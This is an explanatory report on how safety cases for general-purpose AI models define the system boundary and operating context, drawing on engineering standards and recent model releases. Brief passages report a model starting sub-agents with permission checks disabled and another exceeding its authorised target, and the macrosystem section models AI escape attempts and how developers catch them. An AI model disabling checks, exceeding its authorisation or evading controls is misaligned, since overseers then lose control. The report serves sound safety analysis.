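# Defining the System and Its Operating Context in Safety Arguments for General-Purpose AI Models

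## What a safety argument must define before it claims anything

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Usually the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or board of directors uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) connects its rise with accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. The paper also concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though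 most practitioners think they do.

Interest in safety cases for AI grew in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, have included them in their safety policies. Safety cases are awkward to apply to the most capable AI models because these models have no single job and their developers supply them for uses that nobody has listed. Engineers can describe a reactor's job and site before they argue that it is safe.

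### The definition and the words in it

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of a safety case from British defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's current *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) calls for a structured argument and a body of evidence showing that something is "safe for a given application in a given environment". An earlier issue, which Feakins and colleagues quote, has "a given operating environment". The difference matters little, since the 2023 issue separately defines "operating environment" as all the external conditions, natural and induced, that act on a system at a given moment. "Operating context" is a convenient name for application and environment together: the users, tasks, surroundings, permissions and conditions under which somebody claims that the system is safe.

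A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in its environment. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a syringe pump that runs at the wrong dosage rate. Engineers start from that condition and work backwards to the faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor, then add controls until the risk is acceptable. The wrong rate can kill a patient connected to the pump, but it injures no one when the pump is running on a test bench.

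Evidence is information that supports a claim, such as test results, design documents, field records or the operators' training manual. A defeater is a doubt or counter-argument that would undermine a claim if nobody answered it. Suppose the pump has passed a thousand tests, and a reviewer points out that all of them used water, which is thinner than the drug. This objection is a defeater. The UK Ministry of Defence has a narrower term, counter-evidence, for evidence that could refute a specific safety claim. The reviewer has no evidence that the pump fails with the drug, but the claim cannot stand until somebody answers the objection.

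### One robot in two buildings

McDermid and colleagues show how much depends on context by putting the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory.

In the care home, the robot may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably. The obvious hazard is contact, such as an arm pressing too hard on a resident who stumbles into it. The controls include a limit on the force the robot can apply when it touches someone, and close attention to the integrity of its control software.

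In the factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff. A gentle grip does little to protect a technician with both hands inside the machine. The main danger is that the robot starts moving on its own, so the most important control may well be a way to switch off its autonomy before the work begins and switch it back on from a safe distance.

The robot is identical in both buildings, but a reviewer needs different evidence for each, because records of how softly the robot touches people do not show that the off switch works. If the safety case concluded only that "the robot is safe", the reviewer could not tell which of these records it should include.

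Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, arguing that it only makes sense to discuss safety in relation to an environment, because that is where the hazards are. Their usage differs slightly from the one above, which treats the pump's wrong rate as the hazard, but on either usage nobody can list the hazards without knowing the environment. They cite the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. It considers software only for its role in a specific function of a specific aeroplane.

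### The claim as a form with five blanks

The statement that a whole safety case is meant to support is its top-level claim. The vocabulary part of an international series on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim, so a vague claim leaves nothing definite to be confident about. It helps to write the claim as a form:

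> System S has property P, to criterion K, in environment E, over period T.

The wording is for convenience and is not quoted from any standard. E stands for the whole operating context, including the application. Each blank causes a different problem when the author leaves it empty.

Without S, evidence about one system can be used to support a claim about another. The force tests may have used last year's control software. Or the factory robot may be safe only because trained staff follow a lock-out procedure, in which case the procedure is part of the system the argument covers. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements "with defined boundaries", and the possible elements it lists include personnel, procedures and data as well as equipment.

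The property P is safety, but people mean different things by the word. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, where harm means death, injury or damage to health. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that AI researchers use "safety" to cover a much wider range of harms. Two people can agree that a model is safe when one means that it will not help anyone build a weapon and the other means that its medical advice is sound.

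If the criterion K is missing, the argument cannot fail, because no result would count as too bad. Civil aviation has a demanding criterion for some failures: engineers must not expect even one over the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. British defence instead requires risk to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The criterion determines whether the evidence is sufficient. If a robot's true chance of failing on any run is *p*, its chance of completing *n* test runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent. That is ample evidence for a criterion of one failure in a hundred runs, but nearly useless for a criterion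 of one in ten million.

The sum also holds only if later runs resemble the test runs, so the claim must specify the environment, which is the fourth blank (E). A claim without E could naturally be read as covering every environment, which no evidence could support, or only the laboratory where the tests took place, which is of little interest to anyone who wants to use the robot. Makers of automated vehicles fill this blank with an operational design domain, an explicit list of the conditions under which the vehicle should work properly.

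A claim without T can become outdated without anyone noticing. Parts wear out, software changes, and users find new uses for the machine. Small risks also add up. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident per year comes to about 2 per cent over twenty years of service. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until decommissioning, and criticise work on AI for mostly treating it as a document for the day of release.

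Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that happens to fill all five blanks, although they do not use this form. Sorted into it, their entries look like this:

- S: a model with one trillion parameters, together with its safeguards (measures that limit harmful use or behaviour), among them an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to a member of staff.
- P: the model does not cause an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
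- K: the probability of such an event is below 10⁻⁷ per year.
- E: anyone with a free online account can reach the model through an API, an interface that lets other software call it.
- T: the case holds until improvements to the model use up a stated buffer. The buffer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and better scaffolds (a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and permissions) and for some further training. After that the developer must prepare a new case.

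They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but writing the entries down lets readers dispute them. By the same arithmetic as before, a developer would need about thirty million years of operation without such an event to establish K by observation alone. The argument therefore needs other support, and the sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities that the harm would require. T is also unusual because the period ends when there is a measurable change in the model, where most people would have written a date.

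By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, disasters in civil aviation almost always come from badly defined claims rather than bad workmanship. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers check that the requirements deal with all the hazards, a step that depends on how well the environment has been described. For example, in the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the requirements did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Other industries may have a different record, but civil aviation has unusually long experience of writing safety requirements.

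### Where context goes in the notations and in the standard

Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims appear as goals, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions at the bottom point to the evidence. GSN also has separate symbols for context and assumptions, each attached to the goal or strategy it qualifies. For the care home, the goal "contact with the robot does not injure residents" might carry a context symbol describing the home and its residents, and an assumption symbol stating that staff inspect the force sensors every week. These symbols can also record dependencies between systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests arguing that system A operates safely given that system B is in a certain configuration, for example by recording the condition on B as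 an assumption.

In its basic form, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three kinds of node, and none of them is for context. The author writes the conditions into the claim or explains them in the argument node, which shows why the material below it is enough. An author can neglect context in either CAE or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), but the omission is easier to see in GSN because the goal has no context node attached. In CAE, the reader has to notice that some words are missing.

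Feakins and colleagues found a CAE diagram for an AI model in which the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on the evidence, with no argument between them. They object that this misses the core of the method. Leaving out the argument also removes the natural place to explain why the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

The international standard for this is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which engineers know as 15026-2. It covers assurance cases, which include safety cases, and defines an assurance case as an artefact that contains an argument for a claim from tangible evidence "under a given context". It defines context as a list of definitions of terms, basic assumptions, or references to documents about the system. Authors must provide some mechanism that helps to ensure that every identifier in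 the case has an unambiguous definition, is an openly declared parameter, or is a generally accepted term. Evidence must come with a statement of its scope of applicability, uncertainty and assumptions. Under that rule, the robot's contact records would carry a note that they come from a care home.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard is less strict about claims than the five-blank form above. It takes its definition of a claim from the vocabulary part of the series and adds examples, several of which match blanks in the form. One limits the value of a property (a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years), another limits duration (an authentication certificate is valid until a certain date), and others deal with uncertainty about the conditions or the value itself. But the last example, that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed, gives no period or conditions. So the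 standard seems to allow the conditions to appear in the context list instead of in the claim. It also lets the author choose the top-level claim and places no requirements on the quality of the case's contents. A case could therefore follow the standard's structure while its top-level claim left some of the five blanks empty.

### General-purpose models and the organisations around them

A general-purpose model is a trained AI model that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The same model might draft letters in one product, write software in another, and plan the movements of a humanoid robot in a third.

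The model developer is the organisation that designs and trains the model, and usually adds the first layer of safeguards. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the model developer from the downstream developer, a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. The downstream developer writes the scaffold, decides which tools and data the model can access, and chooses the customers.

Under this division of labour, the developer knows most about the model and can say a good deal about S, while the downstream company knows E, often long after the developer has finished training. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must do the early steps of safety engineering, from describing the environment to checking the requirements, and they ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to those companies. McDermid and colleagues call the two kinds of work upstream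 and downstream safety, and report that traditional engineers would not assess a benefit or a risk outside its application. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, accept widespread, open-ended use by many people as an operating context in its own right, though this position is still disputed.

In internal deployment, there is no downstream company. The organisation that developed the model uses it only internally, for instance to write its own code or help with its research. This still counts as deployment because the model does real work. The developer chooses the users, tools and permissions itself, and has the information to fill in all five blanks.

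## Deciding what counts as the system

"The model is safe" could mean that a file of numbers on a disk is safe, or that a chatbot is safe when a company runs it for millions of people, with filters in front of it and a team that reviews flagged conversations. These claims need different evidence, so the author first has to draw the system boundary, which separates what the author claims is safe from what the author treats as its environment. Authors sometimes skip this step. An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case found that it never defined the term "AI model".

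*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that builds robots to work beside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' product code. RobotCorp's engineers could draw the system boundary in at least five places. Each row of the table includes everything in the row above and adds something. The claims are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

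| Inside the boundary | A claim this permits | What becomes environment | A change that would void the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model cannot write working attack software, whatever anyone builds around it | Prompts, tools, filters, users and everything else | Further training, or a new scaffold that brings out the ability |
| Weights, settings and system prompt | The model refuses requests to remove a robot's force limit | Tools, filters, the people typing the requests | A new system prompt or reasoning setting |
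| These with the scaffold and tools | The agent can change only a test copy of the robot's code | Filters, monitors, the rest of the company's network | A new tool, or permission to write to the live copy |
| These with safeguards and monitoring | A monitor flags 99 in 100 deliberately unsafe changes | The staff who read the alarms | A different monitor, or a new way to evade it |
| The whole with its users and organisation | Code from the agent does not lead a robot to injure anyone | The factories that buy the robots, outside attackers | Fewer reviewers, or sales to care homes |

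A wider boundary allows claims that relate more directly to injuries, which are what people care about. It is also harder to defend, because everything inside the boundary needs evidence. If the claim depends on something outside the boundary, that dependence has to be stated as an assumption. For example, if RobotCorp leaves its reviewers outside, it has to assume that they read the alarms.

### The weights and their settings

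Training produces the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A claim about the weights alone is hard to establish, because it has to hold for anything that anyone might later build around them. But such a claim is very convenient, because RobotCorp could rely on it without telling the developer anything about robots.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an inability argument could support such a claim. Testers list the ways in which a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe, then design simpler tasks that anyone following those routes would have to be able to do. They train the model on these tasks and show that it still fails. The conclusion is meant to hold in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The paper identifies scaffolds as a weak point because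 testers will probably not find the best one for every task. They therefore have to argue that they came close enough to what a bad actor could build, or keep watch and reassess when scaffolds improve.

It is hard to measure what a model's weights can do because their score depends on the set-up, which includes the settings, prompt and scaffold. The weights' capability is the highest score they could reach in any set-up that somebody could realistically build. Testers try only a few set-ups, so their best result is a lower bound. A single success proves that the ability is there, but a failure may only mean that the set-up was poor.

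Some safeguards are inside even this narrow boundary. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI models can do, sorts the methods into filtering the training data, changing how the model learns (refusal training, for example), and placing filters and monitors around the finished model. Data filtering and refusal training affect the weights, so every customer who receives the model also receives their effects, although anyone who holds the weights can train them further. Filters and monitors are absent unless the customer installs them too.

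The next boundary includes the settings and the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's messages. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled these requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Results from that site are therefore poor evidence of how the model will behave for a customer who writes a different prompt, even though the weights are the same.

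### One model under two harnesses

A harness is the scaffold that testers put around a model. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, to study how well AI agents explore and learn. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation published two scores for the model: 62.7 per cent under its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent under its Provider Adapter harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

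Under the Standard harness, Astra selects which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use the maximum setting (62.7 against 98.6 per cent).

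The settings matter too, though how much depends on the harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort, 62.7 per cent at maximum and, oddly, 35.2 per cent with effort set to "none". Under the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. A tester who had used only the adapter could reasonably have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters in these games.

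*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra. OpenAI calls the two features it enabled "API settings", while ARC Prize treats them as parts of a harness. A safety case should list these features individually, because people use terms like "settings" and "scaffold" differently.

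The score a safety case should use depends on what it argues. ARC Prize keeps both scores because the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. An inability argument should use the higher score, since a capable attacker will not choose the worse harness. Suppose these puzzles measured a dangerous skill and the developer had set the danger line at 70 per cent. Astra would have scored below the line with the Standard harness but well above it with the adapter. A company that needs its own product to work reliably should instead look at results from the harness it will use.

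Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The technology news site admits that it had published this comparison itself. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 per cent.

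A list of tools can also go out of date while the agent is running. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Permissions can change too. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model starting further agents with their permission checks disabled. These and some related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. To support its claim that the agent can change only a test copy of the code, RobotCorp would need evidence that the agent cannot give wider permissions to itself or to any agent it starts.

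### One set of weights with different safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on coding tasks.

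When Fable's safeguards took effect on that test, an older model completed the task, either Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered Fable's score. It also means that the "Fable 5.1" customers use contains three sets of weights, so a flaw in Opus 4.8 could undermine a safety claim about Fable without any change to Fable's own weights. If the previous version is a guide, the substitution is fairly rare. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the safeguards on Fable 5 took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

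Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what the public will encounter, and it follows good practice by marking which one it used. But the name "Mythos 5.1" also refers to more than one system. The system card describes Mythos as having no safeguards when explaining the choice of tests, but elsewhere as having more permissive safeguards. The announcement says that Anthropic ran the cyber tests with the cybersecurity safeguards off, and that it is releasing Mythos with restrictions on research biology. Mythos also powers Claude Security, a tool that scans code for weaknesses and is available to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE rule that every identifier in a case must be unambiguous, Mythos would need several names.

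Developers can easily omit whether a model was tested with safeguards when they report a result. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in none, but OpenAI does not specify in that sentence whether Astra also ran without them. If both models ran without safeguards, the improvement is in the model, but if only Astra had them, some or all of the improvement might come from the safeguards.

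Monitoring can also depend on another organisation's staff. Under a scheme that Anthropic plans to introduce in stages from late 2026, business customers will store the monitoring data and, by default, carry out any human review. A safety argument that relies on those reviews must either count the customer's reviewers as part of the system or include an explicit assumption about them.

### The macrosystem

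Clymer and colleagues appear to have been the first to define such a wide boundary for advanced AI. They call the system being assessed a "macrosystem", which consists of AI models, other software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting the model's use. Everything the macrosystem interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure, belongs to the "deployment setting". Most members of the public who use a chatbot are therefore outside the boundary, but RobotCorp's engineers could reasonably be included because they check the agent's work as well as use it.

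The developer first describes the macrosystem and the decision at hand, such as whether to give a thousand test users access through a chat window. It then specifies the unacceptable outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers, and states and justifies its assumptions about the setting. After that, it divides the macrosystem into subsystems, which are small groups of AI systems, software and people that are easier to analyse. For example, one copy of GPT-4 and the programs that monitor its outputs would be a subsystem.

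The simplest way to add up the risk assumes that each of *n* subsystems has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe by itself. The total is then

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a million subsystems and a one-in-a-million chance for each, this comes to about 63 per cent. Clymer and colleagues reject the formula, partly because a developer who catches one attempt will respond. Suppose the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one. Once an attempt occurs, what matters is whether some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, and with independent attempts the probability is

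> P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

If an attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, gets caught 49 per cent of the time and otherwise fails unnoticed, the risk that one succeeds before any is caught is 2 per cent, however many copies are running. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they are not fully independent, because an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn about the controls. The paper suggests allowing the systems some practice attempts before measuring their chance of success.

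The 2 per cent figure depends on managers being willing to withdraw a profitable product. If they hesitate, the formula no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. So the case needs evidence about the organisation, such as who can order a withdrawal and how quickly it happens. Even a prompt withdrawal might not be enough for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues list code in products already shipped among the challenges to a claim about taking the agent down.

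Subsystems that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Clymer and colleagues imagine many AI systems trying to break out at once, before the developer can respond to any of them, and a malicious prompt spreading from one system to another. Testing a thousand agents together is much harder than testing one, so they use estimates instead, for example by measuring how much the quality of work improves as the number of agents grows from ten to a hundred to a thousand.

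Teams rarely draw the boundary in a single step. Barrett and colleagues ask the person approving a deployment to understand the system and its environment (the "system-in-context") separately from the argument that the system is safe. When they tried this on RobotCorp, the analysis led them to change both the system and the safety argument. A team that cannot understand a proposed set-up well enough can sometimes choose one that is easier to understand.

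### The model and the system in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also distinguishes a model from a system. Its introductory paragraphs treat a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. It separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot for the public would normally be a general-purpose AI system.

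This distinction affects which duties each company has. Rules for high-risk systems depend largely on a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have duties even when they have no particular purpose in mind. Anthropic's system card names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. A firm that sold its own recruitment tool, built on Claude, would be the provider of that system.

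The EU AI Act's distinction between models and systems does not settle where to draw the boundary in a safety case. Adding an interface turns a model into a system, but the Act's definition of a model does not list which settings, prompts or filters belong to it. Although the Act calls the regulated object a "model", the duties extend well beyond the weights. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must assess risks that may stem from the model's use and must protect its physical infrastructure.

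### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a general objection to safety claims about models. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question makes sense only once someone has specified a context. Most of the essay is about misuse.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, such as a note saying that a deadline is close and asking the reader to open the attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal never shows to the model. So a model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write emails at all. More training would not help, because the request does not contain the information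 that distinguishes a criminal from a marketing department. They make a similar argument about biology, where legitimate researchers also ask most of the questions that a terrorist would need to ask.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this sacrifices far less legitimate use than blocking all emails would. Their argument therefore seems to depend more on how much legitimate use is lost than on principle. A model without information about the context can still refuse a whole category of requests, if the developer is willing to turn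 away the harmless ones too.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its context, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That seems right, but it addresses where to put safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that training models to refuse is useful. Their stronger claim was that we usually cannot determine whether a model is safe by examining it alone.

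An inability argument can show that a model is safe with respect to a certain harm, whatever the user's purpose, if the model cannot help with that harm in any realistic setting. Some safety claims can therefore be about a model alone, provided that they concern a specific harm and the model is too weak to contribute to it. The phishing example does not meet this condition because the model can already do the job. A capable model is not necessarily unsafe, however, since it may do no harm in a well-guarded setting. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes tests of dangerous capabilities as measuring what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Even a capability claim therefore needs to specify the actor or cover all actors.

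Models have become more capable since 2024, so some safety claims can no longer rest on a model's inability to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that would-be bioterrorists could already find the information they needed and would struggle with the laboratory work. Clymer and colleagues also wrote that the models of the time did not appear useful for developing biological weapons. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still argues, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The safety argument can therefore still rest on inability for new weapons, but it needs safeguards for known ones.

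With those safeguards, Anthropic has accepted much of the drawback that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Fable passes requests about life sciences research and development to the Opus models, although many come from honest scientists. Anthropic has enrolled a first group of vetted life scientists to use Mythos instead and expects to open enrolment to others soon. The vetting provides information about the user that the weights do not contain, which supports the essay's main point. Anthropic also reports that harmless medical and elementary biology questions trigger its latest biology safeguards 85 per cent less often than they triggered those that launched with Fable 5.

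In cybersecurity, Fable is allowed to look for weaknesses in software, but its safeguards redirect requests to write code that exploits them. This distinction works to some extent because finding a weakness and exploiting it are different tasks. But a phishing email and an honest one can have the same text, so the phishing example from 2024 still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed relying on email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses. The victim's email provider would normally run these defenses, which puts them outside even the widest system boundary a model developer is likely to draw.

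## Operating context and the operational design domain

Everything outside the system boundary is environment, and a safety case has to describe the parts of it that the claim depends on. Standards and laws use several terms for such descriptions, and the terms overlap enough to cause confusion. A car that drives itself on motorways can illustrate the differences.

### Four terms on one motorway

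An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes this definition from SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The *operational design domain* entry in an international vocabulary for transport systems gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

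ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes for writing these lists. It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, where the car drives itself only under defined conditions. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, and the standard calls its domain unlimited.

Intended use describes what a product is for. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines it as the use the manufacturer intends according to its specifications, instructions and other information. The EU AI Act has a similar term, "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The Act bases this purpose on what the provider says in its instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documents, so a careless advertisement could widen a system's intended purpose.

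ISO 14971 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate abuse. The EU AI Act adds misuse that may result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

A driver who falls asleep in slow traffic on a dry motorway is misusing a level 3 car, because he must be ready to take over, but the car is still inside its ODD. If police divert the traffic onto a country lane, the car leaves its ODD without anyone misusing it. The operating context is wider than any of the other three terms, because it covers the road, the weather, the driver's state and the task he has given the car.

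An ODD describes the conditions a car was designed for, which may differ from those where it is used. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore proposes a separate "target operating domain" that describes the actual deployment, including its specific location. For example, a well-designed system for fair weather may still be a poor choice for a mountain motorway where it rains every other day.

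Engineers do not agree on what an operational design domain (ODD) is. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collect six definitions from the literature. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, and another covers the domain over which it can operate safely. The choice matters for a safety case because if the ODD is defined as wherever the car is safe, then "the car is safe within its ODD" is true of every car and no test could refute it. The SAE definition avoids this problem because it covers the conditions a car is designed for, and a car designed for rain can turn out to be unsafe in rain.

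Osborne and Hawkins prefer the term "operational domain model" and argue that this model is only part of the context. The writer of a safety argument also has to describe what the system can do without human help and which scenarios may arise as it does so. For example, a failed sensor on an airport shuttle may be harmless on an empty straight road but dangerous at a pedestrian crossing.

### What engineers use a domain for

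A domain limits the list of hazards. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, which writes standards for vehicle development, explains that the types of scenario a vehicle may encounter depend on its domain. The motorway system will not meet traffic lights or cyclists turning left, but it may meet pedestrians, because people climb out of broken-down cars. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) accept in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. Some hazardous scenarios inside the domain will therefore go unassessed, and the aim is to keep them as few as possible.

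The list of hazards also depends on how much detail the domain contains. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain mentions "doors" without giving their material. Some sensors, such as lidar, cannot detect translucent doors, so analysts working from this domain would miss an important hazard. But a domain that recorded the colour and texture of every cabinet would be too large to analyse. Osborne and Hawkins suggest starting with a rough description and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. For instance, engineers can start with "moisture" and, once they have chosen tyres and cameras, decide whether the problem is water on the floor or droplets on a lens.

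A domain also determines which test evidence is relevant. Suppose engineers describe every journey by five attributes (rain, light, traffic speed, road surface and lane markings), each with four levels. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations to sample, and ten attributes would give more than a million. If the domain permits only one level of rain and one of light, the original 1,024 fall to 64. The engineers can then concentrate their tests on those 64, and a reviewer can reject results from other conditions. According to University of York guidance on vehicles, developers who cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further.

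Finally, the car has to detect the boundary of its domain, so a limit on rainfall is of little use if the car cannot measure rain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses the rain sensor for its automatic wipers. The wipers switch to their rapid setting in lighter rain than the domain's limit, so the car can treat that setting as the boundary and react before it reaches the limit. Other boundaries are harder to detect. A farm robot may be able to work in rain but not in snow, so on a cold day it has to determine when sleet has become snow.

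The guidance asks developers to examine four situations: approaching the domain boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the car might detect the boundary too early or too late, fail to detect it, detect one that isn't there, or keep relying on a detection for too long or too short a time. In patchy rain, a car could switch in and out of its domain every few seconds. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it may be better to treat the car as outside its domain for some minimum period.

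### Staying safe outside the domain

The York guidance splits the claim that an autonomous system is safe throughout its life into two parts. The developer has to show that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it "remains sufficiently safe" outside it.

To support the claim about conditions outside the operational design domain, the developer must show that the system can detect when it is leaving the domain, that it then follows a strategy that keeps it safe enough, and that crossing the boundary does not itself create dangers. For example, a car that can drive itself only on motorways must detect that it is leaving its domain when an accident closes some lanes and traffic is diverted onto a minor road.

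This requirement is more modest than handling the unlimited environment that the domain was supposed to exclude. The car does not have to drive well on the minor road, only to have a "minimum risk strategy" for a period that Hawkins and colleagues expect to be short. They also concede that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine, so they ask for the main differences from the domain instead of a complete list.

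The right strategy depends on the system. A robot submarine that has sunk too deep can rise, and a satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun and wait for commands. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. After discussing robotaxis in San Francisco, the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) warns that stopping is not always the safest or most desirable way for a car to fail.

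Handing control to a person has problems too. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, their skills fade with disuse, and handovers tend to happen when conditions are difficult.

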